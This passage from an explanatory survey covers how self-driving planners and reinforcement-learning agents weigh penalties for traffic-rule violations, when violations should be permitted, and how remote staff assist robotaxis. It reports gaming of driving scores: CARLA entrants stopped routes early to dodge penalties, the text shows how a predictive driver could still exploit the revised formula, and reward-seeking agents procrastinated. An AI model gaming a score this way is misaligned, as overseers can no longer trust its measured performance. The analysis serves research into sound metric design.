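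Large penalties also magnify the effect of errors in the car's measurements. If the camera misplaces a lane line by five centimetres, a weight of a million per metre adds a false penalty of 50,000, and the planner will swerve hard to avoid it. When two rules conflict, making both penalties enormous doesn't help, because the car's choice depends on their ratio.

The ratio between penalties is hard to control because violations come in different units. *Friction-Adaptive Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* scales its limits to make them comparable, then lets several of them share one slack variable at each moment. Only the largest scaled violation counts, so a car that has exceeded one limit can exceed the others to the same degree without adding to the penalty. The paper also mentions the alternative of giving every limit its own slack variable and weight, which means more numbers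 to choose.

*Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) addresses the problem in a planner that learns. It divides each violation by a typical physical scale, squares the result, and then divides the rule's total penalty by a running average updated during training. This keeps a rule from dominating just because its penalties are large numbers. However, a rule that the planner seldom breaks tends to have a small average, so each violation of it counts for more. The relative weight of two rules therefore depends partly on the training scenes, not only on how serious anyone thinks the violations are.

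### Adding and removing penalties in learned drivers

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and penalties, and gradually adopts the behaviour with the highest total. Two recent projects trained simulated drivers this way and tested the effect of individual penalties.

*MindDrive* (2025) further trains a model that has learned to imitate driving, using penalties for collisions, running red lights, leaving the road or route, and ignoring stop signs. The collision penalty raised the success rate by 1.4 per cent over imitation alone. Adding the red-light penalty made emergency braking 8.97 per cent better than under imitation alone, but overtaking, which the penalty was not meant to affect, became noticeably worse. The paper attributes this to conflicting reward signals. Adding the stop-sign penalty then brought a large overall improvement.

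*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) rewards a driving model for following rules from the British Highway Code, and removes the rules from training one at a time. Removing Rule 125, on speed, increased violations only marginally, because the model had already learned suitable speeds by imitation and the other rules reinforced them. Removing Rule 126, on stopping distances, or the rule labelled H made compliance much worse. The right size for a penalty therefore also depends on what the model has already learned, and a speeding penalty that looks unnecessary with one set of training data might be essential with another.

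Both projects switched a rule's reward or penalty on or off but did not test different sizes. The most detailed evidence about penalty size comes from games.

### Restraining bolts

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and other researchers in Vienna work on "restraining bolts", which are sets of rules written in temporal logic. Each rule has a number that engineers add to an agent's ordinary rewards during training.

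AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an article by Ciabattoni and Neufeld, describes a method that originally rewarded an agent for complying with rules. Logically, an agent satisfies a rule such as "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop" whenever there are no pedestrians, so it can collect rewards on an empty road and may learn to put off arriving. In some settings, the agent either ignores the rule or procrastinates, whatever the size of the reward. The researchers therefore switched to penalising violations. This problem is a good reason to prefer penalties to bonuses in any planner that adds up a score over time.

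The sizes still came from trial and error until Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, found a way to calculate them. The designer ranks the rules. A program works out the expected reward and violations of every pattern of behaviour that could be best under some set of penalties, and picks the pattern that the ranking favours. It then looks for the smallest penalties $r_1, \dots, r_N$ that make this pattern win:

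$$\text{minimise } r_1 + \dots + r_N \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^* - \sum_i r_i v_i^* \;\ge\; R - \sum_i r_i v_i + \epsilon$$

Here $R$ is the expected reward of a rival pattern and $v_i$ is its expected violations of rule $i$, with later events counting for less. Starred symbols are the same quantities for the favoured pattern, and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. As with the car on the line, each penalty must be just large enough to cancel the agent's gain from breaking the rule.

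One test of the method uses a merchant who crosses a small grid to sell wood and ore. The top rule is to reach the market before sunset, and the second is to stay out of areas with bandits. The only way to the market leads through one such area. With the calculated penalties, the merchant goes through that area but avoids a second bandit area, even though the route through it would pass more resources.

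Surprisingly, the top rule needed a smaller penalty (15.5 points) than the rule about bandits (57.5 points), probably because reaching the market also earns the merchant its ordinary reward. An expert who gave the more important rule the larger penalty would have got the order wrong. In another test on the same kind of map, the merchant had to keep moving towards the market and a different second rule applied. The rule about bandits then needed only 2.9 points, about a twentieth as much.

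This is strong evidence that the right penalty depends on the situation as much as on the rule. It is also discouraging for anyone hoping to calculate penalties for real roads. For two rules on this small grid, the first calculation took about two and a half hours on a computer with up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

### Searching for penalties in Pac-Man

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, searched for good penalties instead of calculating exact ones. Their agents play Pac-Man, earning points by eating pellets and, at certain times, extra points by eating ghosts. For each set of rules, they tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 points, trained five agents with each combination and tested each agent in 1,000 games. Training one agent for the harder rule sets takes about five hours on one processor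 core, so a single search could take about 2,500 hours of processor time.

The search worked well with one rule, against eating ghosts. As the penalty rose, violations and scores both fell until neither changed much, so overestimating the penalty beyond that point does little harm. Agents trained with the chosen penalty of 1,637 points ate fewer than 0.01 ghosts per game, compared with more than 3.6 without the rule, and their average score dropped from about 1,500 to between 840 and 870.

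Penalties were harder to set when two rules conflicted. The "hungry" rule required the agent to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, and the "vegan" rule forbade eating any. The hungry rule had priority, so the best an agent could do was eat exactly one ghost. If the vegan penalty was too high, the agent broke the hungry rule more often. The table compares agents trained with the same penalties using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN.

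| | Vegan violations per game | Games that broke the hungry rule | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no rules | 3.64 | 73% | 85% | 1,498 |
| PPO, both rules | 1.03 | 4% | 82% | 909 |
| DQN, both rules | 0.09 | 41% | 18% | 44 |

PPO came close to the ideal of one ghost per game. DQN mostly obeyed the less important rule and lost most of its games. A regulator who published the penalties for cars to use would have approved both agents.

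The search needs a formula to judge which trained agent is best. Neufeld and colleagues add each agent's game score to its compliance with every rule, after multiplying the compliance by $b$ for each step up the ranking. They chose $b = 10$, so a rule one rank higher counts ten times as much. A very large $b$ would reproduce a strict ranking, which they consider too rigid. In a test with a milder version of the vegan rule, raising $b$ slightly improved compliance with the top rule but greatly worsened compliance with the lower one.

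Under this approach, a designer judges the agent's behaviour and the search sets the penalties. That seems sensible, since people can say whether they accept an agent that runs a red light once in a thousand trips. But somebody still has to choose $b$, and the penalties are tuned to one maze with two ghosts. The agent also breaks the rules in thousands of practice games, which a car can do only in a simulator.

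### Repairing a trained agent

Engineers may notice bad behaviour only after training. Adam and Eiter give the example of a self-driving car that obeys every traffic rule but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed. Retraining the car with a new rule takes time, so their logic program corrects the trained agent's moves instead, as it did in Pac-Man.

In a garden game on a large grid without moving creatures, an agent that took the shortest way to its target trampled 11.2 plants on average. The number fell to 6.0 when the program looked one move ahead and to 2.7 when it looked six moves ahead. Adam and Eiter also applied the method to a router that decides which data to store. One rule forbade keeping low-priority items for too long, and violations fell by between 81 and 95 per cent in the five test scenarios. A second rule forbade deleting high-priority items too soon. Its violations disappeared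 in four scenarios but fell only from 95 to 88 in the fifth, because requests for such items had filled the memory and some violations were inevitable.

This is the most practical of the learning methods for handling unforeseen situations, because engineers can add a rule overnight. They still have to choose numbers, however. For the garden game, Adam and Eiter gave earlier violations more weight than later ones, penalised plans that went round in circles and added a bonus for reaching the target. Someone also has to notice the fast overtaking before writing a rule against it.

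Schmitt (2025), in *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP-Planning on RL-Training for the FrozenLake and Extensions*, compared planning with penalties in a game where an agent slides across a frozen lake. Penalties improved compliance but risked slow learning or poor behaviour overall. Agents learned fixed rules but had much more trouble with rules that depended on a moving obstacle or applied only after another violation, both of which are common in traffic.

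The experiments with restraining bolts, repairs and frozen lakes show how penalties work in small worlds where researchers can count every violation, but none of them involved driving. Streets present far more kinds of situations, which makes good penalties for driving harder to find.

### When a driving score rewards stopping

Penalties also help decide who wins driving competitions, and the results show the problems that a badly chosen formula can cause. Research teams compare their driving software on the public leaderboard for CARLA, an open driving simulator. The software's score on a route is the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1.

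Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, hitting a pedestrian had a coefficient of 0.50, running a red light 0.70 and running a stop sign 0.80. Each infraction multiplied the score by its coefficient, so running ten red lights left $0.7^{10}$, or less than 3 per cent, of the score. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) showed in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* that this encouraged teams to end a route early. The incentive was strongest on long routes, and the later version of the leaderboard had validation routes of about 12 kilometres with around 100 difficult situations each.

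The organisers confirmed that teams had noticed. According to CARLA, participants had worked out that the best strategy was to stop after a certain percentage of the route, because driving on risked more in penalties than standing still. In March 2025 they changed the formula. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new penalty factor as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

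where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.4 for a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. The table shows the effect on a driver that runs one red light in every tenth of the route.

| Share of the route completed | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 30% | 10.3 | 13.6 |
| 60% | 7.1 | 17.6 |
| 100% | 2.8 | 20.0 |

This driver now scores highest by finishing the route, whereas giving up after 30 per cent of it was best under the old formula.

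The CARLA team expected the change to end early stopping. It removes the incentive to stop early for a driver that makes mistakes at a steady rate, but not for one that can predict when it is about to commit an infraction. A driver that has completed 90 per cent of a route without an infraction scores 90 if it stops there. If it finishes the route but runs a red light on the way, it scores 71, and if it hits a pedestrian, it scores 50, so stopping early gives a higher score in both cases.

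The new formula also becomes more lenient as a driver breaks more rules. Running the first red light takes away 29 per cent of the score, but running the eleventh takes away only 7 per cent of the remaining score. Under the old formula, running any red light took away 30 per cent of the remaining score.

The coefficients would be strange penalties for a real car. Some CARLA scenes can block the car indefinitely, and the simulator releases it after four minutes with a penalty of 0.4, the same as for running a red light. That may be sensible in a contest meant to reward finishing the route, but a planner that used the same numbers on the road would rate running a red light to get past a broken-down van as no worse than waiting four minutes behind it.

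*VehicleArena* (2026), a newer simulated city, subtracts points from 100 instead. A driver loses 20 points for speeding for five seconds or more, 20 for nearly hitting a pedestrian, 10 for turning without a signal and 5 for stopping without a good reason. Running a red light or causing a collision reduces the score to zero. The deduction for an unjustified stop repeats every five seconds, so a driver can't protect its score by standing still and would reach zero after 98 seconds. Because the score can't fall below zero, a driver that has run a red light can't lose any more points, and software trained to maximise this score would have no reason to drive carefully for the rest of the trip.

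A penalty formula can also make comparisons between drivers misleading. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) points out that under CARLA's multiplied penalties, a driver with a constant rate of infractions could score lower by completing more of the route. For long routes, the paper therefore uses a normalised score that Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed.

### Where could the numbers come from?

Traffic fines are an obvious starting point because lawmakers have already set them and anybody can look them up. *ROMAN* (2026) similarly bases its weights on official penalty regulations, along with a driver training manual. A language model reads both, estimates how severe and how common each violation is, and gives each one a weight with a written justification. *ROMAN* uses these weights to generate difficult test scenes for self-driving software, not to plan a car's route. Rough weights are good enough for this,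 because a mistake only means that engineers test a less important scene first.

Fines are less suitable for planning. Lawmakers set them partly to deter drivers who expect not to get caught, and the fine for running a red light is normally the same at an empty junction as at a crowded one. An engineer would also still have to decide how much delay or discomfort is equivalent to a 100-dollar fine.

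Crash statistics come closer to measuring the harm that a penalty should reflect. An engineer could multiply the probability that a violation causes an injury by the seriousness of the injury. But the statistics describe human drivers, who may cross a solid line because they are drunk or impatient, while a self-driving car would cross slowly and with a clear view. If the planner already penalises the risk of collisions that its sensors can detect, the penalty for crossing the line should cover only the remaining harm, such as collisions with vehicles hidden from view and confusion among other drivers. Otherwise, the planner would count the same risk twice.

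The merchant's penalties suggest that the experts Tummala and Inclezan have in mind shouldn't set the size of each penalty directly, because the size that produces a given behaviour depends on the agent's other rewards. They could be more useful judging how the agent behaves.

In *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou and colleagues showed ordinary people different ways of driving through 92 traffic scenes and asked which they preferred. Measurements of how far each trajectory broke 14 driving rules predicted the answers with high accuracy. Comparisons like these can put limits on a penalty. If most people would rather wait one minute behind a van than cross the line, but would rather cross than wait five minutes, the penalty for crossing lies between the penalties for one and five minutes of delay.

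Asking people to judge whole driving situations is probably the best way to set penalties for everyday trade-offs, since no one has to think in points. It is less reliable for rare and dangerous trade-offs, because people watching a scene on a screen don't share its risks. They may also approve of common habits, such as rolling through stop signs, that cause injuries too rarely for any one person to notice.

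### Arguing from values

Bench-Capon and Modgil doubt that calculation can resolve complex moral choices, and they want an agent to reason about what its rules are for. Their example is a park where bollards protect visitors by keeping vehicles out, but also keep out the ambulance when a visitor has a heart attack. A penalty for entering the park would let the ambulance in only if somebody had set it low enough beforehand. An agent that knows the rule exists for safety can work out that it should enter.

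In one method, each argument for an action is based on a value that the action promotes, such as safety or progress. An objection defeats the argument unless the argument's value ranks higher than the objection's. The agent needs a ranking of values but no penalties.

Their traffic example is similar to the broken-down van. An obstacle blocks a car's lane on a British road, and the car can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement. An oncoming driver has the same five options, which makes 25 combinations. If the car continues or slows down, it hits the obstacle. If it stops, it is safe but makes no progress. If it changes lane, the outcome depends on whether the oncoming driver stops, and if it mounts the pavement, it may hit pedestrians. A car that ranks safety above progress therefore stops. When nobody is coming, the car changes lane, because it can make progress without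 endangering anyone. This reasoning determines whether the car should break the rule and how best to break it.

The ranking of values could come from court decisions, which often show which value a judge put first, or from fables and parables, which people wrote to teach such priorities. Bench-Capon and Modgil prefer these sources to statistical learning from large sets of cases, because exceptions are rare by nature and a single judgment from a high court can establish one. They think several rankings may be morally acceptable and that agents need not all use the same one.

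In *Normative Narrator*, Neufeld and van Berkel used both violation counts and values to limit what a simulated taxi may do. Their program counts how many rules each action would break and lets the taxi choose only among the actions that break the fewest. If several actions tie and all of them break a rule, the program compares the values behind the rules, ranking safety above duty to the passenger. In a hurricane, the taxi has to head for a safe place, even if the passenger wants to go to a hotel.

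The program reduced the taxi's failures to head for safety when it should have from about seven per trip to zero. It also reduced the share of passengers delivered from 98 per cent to 55, partly because the taxi waited in safe places for so long that it ran out of time. Some of those missed deliveries are reasonable in a hurricane. But the program treats every violation as equally bad except when breaking ties, which amounts to giving every rule a penalty of one.

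Values are the better guide when a situation is new and all the reasons favor the same action, as with the ambulance in the park. They help less when the car has to weigh a small amount of one value against a large amount of another. Ranked rules have the same weakness. Bench-Capon and Modgil leave to future work how much an action promotes a value. When the outcome depends on what an oncoming driver will do, they suggest, among other options, calculating expected values, which again requires numbers.

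## What should trigger a permitted violation

Penalties, rankings and values help a planner choose among violations, but a person or a system must also judge whether the situation is serious enough to justify one. A car that treats every late commuter as an emergency will break rules routinely, but it still needs to recognise real emergencies, such as a bleeding passenger, so that it can exceed the speed limit when necessary.

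Published designs permit a violation when a person sets a switch, when a search fails to find a lawful trajectory, or when a collision is predicted.

### A switch that a person sets

In the planner by Tummala and Inclezan, a single fact, either "emergency" or "non-emergency", determines whether the solver puts time or penalties first. The car's controller adds this fact to the description of the planning problem, along with the starting point and the destination. The program does not check whether the fact is true.

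A manual switch suits urgent trips because a person may know things the sensors can't detect, such as how badly a passenger is hurt. Its use is also easy to audit if the system records who set it and when.

The emergency setting doesn't help when a lorry pulls out, because nobody could set it in time. At a fire, it would make matters worse, because it only makes the car hurry when the car should follow the firefighters' directions. If a van blocks the road, the car doesn't need the setting, because even in non-emergency mode it passes the van if no lawful route exists.

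The switch is also crude because it covers the whole trip and relaxes every rule at once, except those the engineers have marked as protecting people. A passenger who needs to reach a hospital within five minutes gets the same plan as one who needs to reach it within the hour. An engineer could require the controller to enter a reason and a deadline, limit which rules the switch relaxes, and make it expire after a few minutes.

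### A search that starts with lawful trajectories

Halder and colleagues place their planner inside a longer sequence:

1. An ordinary planner looks for a trajectory that meets every rule.
2. If it finds none, a repair program may try to correct a trajectory that breaks one.
3. If that fails too, the minimum-violation planner finds the trajectory that breaks the rules least, according to their ranking.
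4. A safety operator or an automatic verifier reviews this trajectory.
5. With approval, the car drives it. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

Failure of the first two steps triggers a permitted violation, so the car never breaks a rule it could have kept. Halder and colleagues developed only the planner for the third step and left open how the reviewer should decide.

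The van triggers this sequence only if a rule requires the car to make progress, as in Halder and colleagues' example. Without such a rule, the first step succeeds and the car waits.

But a rule like that also conflicts with every red light, where the car must either run the light or make no progress. The minimum-violation planner would sensibly wait, but waiting would count as a violation, and a reviewer would have to approve it. To avoid an approval request at every junction, the engineers would have to exempt red lights and ordinary queues from the progress rule.

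An urgent trip never triggers the sequence, because a clear road always offers a lawful trajectory. An emergency scene triggers it only if the car understands the officer's signals and has a rule to obey them. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, a 2022 survey, describes this kind of recognition as hard enough to require ["General Intelligence"]. Better recognition would help with hand signals, but not with facts the sensors can't detect.

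If a collision with a lorry is imminent and every lawful trajectory hits it, the search for a safe, lawful trajectory correctly fails, but a human reviewer is too slow to approve a violation. The fail-safe manoeuvre doesn't solve this, because it would also have to break a rule to avoid the lorry. The car therefore needs either an automatic check that takes milliseconds or advance permission for this kind of violation.

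 The same survey, *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, suggests calculating backup plans beforehand, which would save some of that time.

### A predicted collision

D'Amato and colleagues let a car set aside the traffic code only to avoid or lessen an imminent collision. For an obstacle in the lane, the simplest version of this trigger compares the distance $d$ to the obstacle with the distance the car needs to stop:

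$$d < \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at speed $v$ with braking deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop, ignoring any delay before it brakes. At 30 mph, with braking of 7 metres per second squared, that is about 13 metres. If a stationary vehicle comes into view 20 metres ahead, the car can stop in its lane. If the vehicle comes into view only 10 metres ahead, the car can't stop in time, so it is allowed to cross the line.

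The ranked planner by Veer and colleagues has no separate trigger for violations. In the scenes with a stationary vehicle ahead, it still behaved similarly, leaving the lane only when the car was going too fast to stop.

An imminent-crash trigger relies on things the sensors can measure, and the permission ends when the danger does. But it doesn't always settle what the car should do. In Censi and colleagues' scenario with both lanes blocked, the car's choice between two collisions depended on how they ranked fault. The trigger also misses most situations in which nobody is about to crash.

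| Situation | Emergency switch | Search with approval | Predicted collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent collision | Missed, no time to set it | Caught, but a human reviewer is too slow | Caught |
| Blocked road | Not needed if there is no lawful route | Caught if a rule requires progress | Missed, since the car can stop |
| Urgent trip or threatened passenger | Caught if the controller knows | Missed | Missed |
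| Emergency scene | Missed, and hurrying is the wrong response | Caught if the car understands the directions | Missed unless a collision is imminent |

A car could combine several triggers. It could break a rule without approval to avoid a collision, require human approval to get around a blocked road, and have a switch for urgent trips. But every trigger sometimes goes off by mistake, so using more of them causes more false alarms.

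### How sure does the car have to be?

Suppose an emergency is real with probability $p$. Let $B$ be the benefit of breaking the rule if it is real, and $V$ the cost of the violation, including the risk to other people. The car incurs $V$ whether or not the emergency is real, so breaking the rule pays only when

$$pB > V, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{V}{B}$$

$B$ is the gain over the best lawful alternative. If an ambulance would reach the passenger almost as soon as the car could reach the hospital, $B$ is small even when a life is at stake.

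When emergencies are rare, $p$ can be low even if the detector is good. If one trip in 10,000 involves a real medical emergency and a detector catches 95 per cent of them, a million trips will include 100 emergencies and the detector will catch 95. The table shows how $p$ changes with the false-alarm rate.

| Share of ordinary trips with a false alarm | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real | Acting pays if $B$ is more than |
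|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | about 10,000 | 0.9 per cent | 106 times $V$ |
| 0.1 per cent | about 1,000 | 8.7 per cent | 12 times $V$ |
| 0.01 per cent | about 100 | 49 per cent | 2 times $V$ |

If $B$ is 50 times $V$, the car should clearly act when the emergency is certain to be real. But with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, acting on every alarm would bring a benefit of 95 × 50 = 4,750 and a penalty of about 10,100, both in units of $V$. At 0.1 per cent, the benefit would be the same and the penalty only about 1,100.

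The same detector's alarms would be right much more often for a more common problem. If one trip in 100 involved a real emergency, about half the alarms would be real even with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

A second check can make up for a poor detector. If a remote worker speaks to the passenger and rules out nine in ten false alarms without dismissing any real ones, the chance that a remaining alarm is real rises from 0.9 to 8.7 per cent. Checking takes time, and the delay matters little behind a van but a great deal before a collision. If a car travelling at 30 mph waits half a second to be surer that a pedestrian will step out, it has almost seven metres less in which to react.

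### Sleeping passengers and false claims

Driverless taxis have produced a real estimate of $p$. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that emergency services received 99 calls about "sleepers" in Waymo's first nine months in Austin. Remote staff first speak to the passenger through the car's speakers and look through the interior cameras. If the passenger doesn't respond, company protocols often require staff to call 911, according to Slashdot's *Dozens of Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg article. If the remote worker can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the case as a possible heart attack. Only about 3 per cent of such calls end with a trip to hospital.

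If those trips are the real emergencies, $p$ is 0.03 and acting is worthwhile only when $B$ is more than 33 times $V$. Sending an ambulance probably meets this threshold, because a heart attack can kill within minutes and an unnecessary call takes up some of a crew's time. Speeding through red lights to a hospital is much harder to defend when the passenger is almost certainly asleep. The 0.03 figure is only a rough guide, since some passengers may need treatment on the spot, and it doesn't apply to people who are awake and asking for help.

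Passengers who are awake may also lie. Suppose one passenger in 10,000 has a real emergency and one in 1,000 falsely claims one to save time. About 9 per cent of claims are then real. False claims may also become more common if they work, whereas a faulty sensor's false alarms don't increase because the car acts on them. If passengers learn that the emergency button saves ten minutes and one in 100 starts to misuse it, only about 1 per cent of claims will be real.

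The best remedy for false medical claims is probably to make them useless to passengers who are merely late. The car could respond to a medical claim by driving to the nearest hospital or to meet an ambulance, instead of hurrying to the original destination. Tesla's remote staff can already talk to passengers and change the destination, according to the company's 2026 letter to US senator Edward Markey. A company could also charge for false claims, but a high charge might deter people who are unsure how ill they are.

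Threats are harder to verify because a passenger may be unable to speak freely, and the person making the threat may be in the car. If somebody outside is blocking the car or hitting the windows, the car's cameras can confirm part of the passenger's account, but driving off could injure that person. Stopping, the usual fail-safe manoeuvre, may be what the attacker wants.

Seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, answered Markey's questions about remote assistance in February and March 2026. None of them said in their letters what a car may do when somebody threatens a passenger, although Markey hadn't asked about that. At Motional, the staff who approve manoeuvres can't see or hear the inside of the car, so they couldn't judge for themselves whether a passenger's claim of being threatened was true. Companies could set out a policy in documents such as the Passenger Safety Plan. Waymo submitted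 an updated version of its plan to California's utilities regulator for approval in *Advice Letter 0004*.

### What remote staff can approve

Some companies already use a procedure like the one Halder and colleagues describe. When a Motional car meets a situation it can't resolve, such as unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends a proposed plan to a remote worker. The worker approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked area. At May Mobility, remote staff can approve choices outside a vehicle's "pre-approved driving behavior".

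In the design published by Halder and colleagues, the reviewer decides last, whereas at these companies the car checks again after the human has approved and can still refuse. This makes sense on a blocked road, because an oncoming vehicle may appear between the request and the answer. But the second check has to work, and Senator Markey's office notes that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on every company's claim that its cars would ignore dangerous advice.

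The letters don't make clear whether staff may approve a manoeuvre that breaks a traffic law. A plan can be unusual for the car but lawful, so the letters are better evidence that remote approval is practical than that companies use it to permit violations.

Remote approval is too slow to help a car avoid a collision. Waymo says in its letter that requests are answered in "a matter of seconds" on average and that remote assistance isn't designed for avoiding collisions in real time. The typical one-way signal delay is about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Even if a worker decided instantly, a car at 30 mph would travel four to seven metres during the round trip.

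If nobody answers, the car needs a safe default. Aurora's driverless lorries, for example, would carry out a manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. Treating silence as a refusal makes sense for most requests, but it doesn't solve the van problem if staff are too busy to reply. Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for some 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43, according to its post *Advice, not control* (2026). That can be enough when few cars need help at once, but not when a city-wide problem affects hundreds.

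According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), none of the seven companies disclosed how often remote staff intervene, so outsiders cannot tell how heavy the workload is. Motional did report that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6 per cent by 2026. It attributes the drop to cars getting better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles.

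Motional also trains its cars on plans that staff have reviewed. This reduces the need for help, but if staff approved violations, the cars could learn to commit them without staff review. Engineers would have to keep those examples separate.

Even with approval, a trigger doesn't help if the car can't carry out the manoeuvre. The Verge Today's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters* describes a recording in which a remote worker told an emergency dispatcher that the highway patrol had turned everyone around, "but unfortunately our car is not able to turn around". The worker understood the situation and wanted officers to drive the car away.

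Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the car and its remote assistant should be judged by whether they are acceptably safe together. By that standard, a reviewer who approves almost everything adds delay but little safety, so companies should measure how often reviewers reject bad plans as well as how quickly they answer.

### Reasons that other people could accept

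A trigger should also produce reasons that the company can defend afterwards. Singh and Singh, in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (2023), draw on court cases and on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas to work out when an agent may justifiably depart from a norm, which can be a law or a social rule. They apply three tests to a car that drives on the wrong side of the road to avoid a collision:

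- **Objective:** is there evidence that a collision was imminent?
- **Subjective:** did the car believe that it was, even if it was mistaken?
- **Practical:** was the manoeuvre wise in the circumstances, or did it risk several head-on collisions to avoid a minor one?

The subjective test may be easier to apply to a car than to a person. A court has to infer what a driver believed, but a car can record the probability it calculated and the alternatives it rejected.

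Singh and Singh turn the tests into three questions that an agent can ask before it acts. The argument for breaking a norm has two premises, that the agent ought to protect its client's interest and that breaking the norm would do so. The agent should break the norm only if this argument withstands all three questions. For difficult cases, they suggest asking a human or training a program to answer the questions.

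Singh and Singh also conclude that an agent has no duty to break a norm if it can't predict the harm from following it. Their conclusion follows *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, in which railway workers were helping a man onto a train when fireworks in his package exploded and harmed a bystander. A New York court held that the railway wasn't negligent because its workers couldn't have foreseen that harm. A car behind the van therefore needn't cross the line just because somebody in the queue might be ill, but an ambulance siren behind it would make the harm foreseeable.

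They think people can overlook speeding on an urgent trip to hospital if nobody gets hurt, but probably not if somebody does. They found no court case on this point, although *People v. Morris*, about the motorcyclist hurrying home to his girlfriend, comes close. A rule that depends on how the trip turned out is little help to a planner, which has to decide beforehand. It can only estimate the risk to others and include it in $V$.

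The emergency switch does poorly on these tests unless the controller records evidence for setting it. The simulated car that drives at 85 mph in a 25 mph zone fails the practical test even if the emergency is real. The search with approval can show that the car found no lawful trajectory, but the reviewer must still judge whether the violation was wise. A predicted collision does best on the objective and subjective tests because the sensor data and the prediction are both recorded.

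The objective test also conflicts with the probability threshold if it requires the emergency to have been real. In the example with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and a benefit 50 times the harm, the car is right to act on every alarm, even though more than nine in ten are false. The objective test should therefore be whether the evidence at the time supported a high enough probability of an emergency. Florida's necessity defence similarly requires only a reasonable belief in the danger. A company that relies on this would need to show how often its alarms have been right, which it can't do from a single car's records.

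## What cars on the road have shown

Supporters of strict rules worry that a car allowed to break rules in an emergency will start breaking them on ordinary trips, while critics worry that a car without that permission will block an ambulance. Both sides can point to incidents in the United States, most involving Waymo's driverless taxis or Tesla's driver assistance system. But an incident is evidence about penalties only if a different penalty could have changed the car's behaviour, and news reports often leave out why the car behaved as it did.

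### Three causes of the same behaviour

In October 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones. The petition concerns about 1,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The agency had four reports, three of them from social media, and none involved a crash.

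If the allegation is true, there are at least three possible explanations:

- Tesla's engineers deliberately let the car exceed speed limits a little, for example to keep up with other traffic.
- The car's cameras missed the sign.
- The software had the street's normal limit but no rule that lowers it during school hours.

A parent on the pavement can't tell these apart, but they need different repairs. Suppose the planner's penalty for speeding is

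$$w \cdot \max(0,\ v - \hat{m})$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $\hat{m}$ is the speed limit in its model of the scene, and $w$ is the penalty for each mph over the limit. The street's normal limit is 35 mph, the school limit is 20, and the car drives at 30. If $\hat{m}$ is 35 because of a missed sign or a missing rule, the penalty is zero, and it stays at zero even if an engineer multiplies $w$ by a thousand. If $\hat{m}$ is 20, the penalty is $10w$, and a larger $w$ will slow the car down.

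Engineers can test whether a car sped because it lacked the correct speed limit or because its penalty for speeding was too small by replaying the scene in a simulator with the correct limit. If the car still speeds, the penalty is too small. Outsiders can't run this test, so they depend on what companies and regulators disclose.

It can be hard to separate a design choice from a perception error, because a planner may work with probabilities. If the software estimates a 10 per cent chance that a school bus has its red lights on, the expected penalty for passing is a tenth of the full penalty. A large enough penalty would still make the car wait. Designers therefore also choose how cautiously a car behaves when its software is unsure.

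### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. In some cases, though, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer before crossing. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment.

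Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The first hours went well, but at about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal and answers took longer. Some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Waymo's fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area during those eleven hours. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of them, and people had to retrieve it manually after the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. SFCTA also said that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably confused stops with cars. Waymo points out that some of the stops were caused by congestion or other drivers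 rather than by dark traffic lights.

According to SFCTA, Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut.

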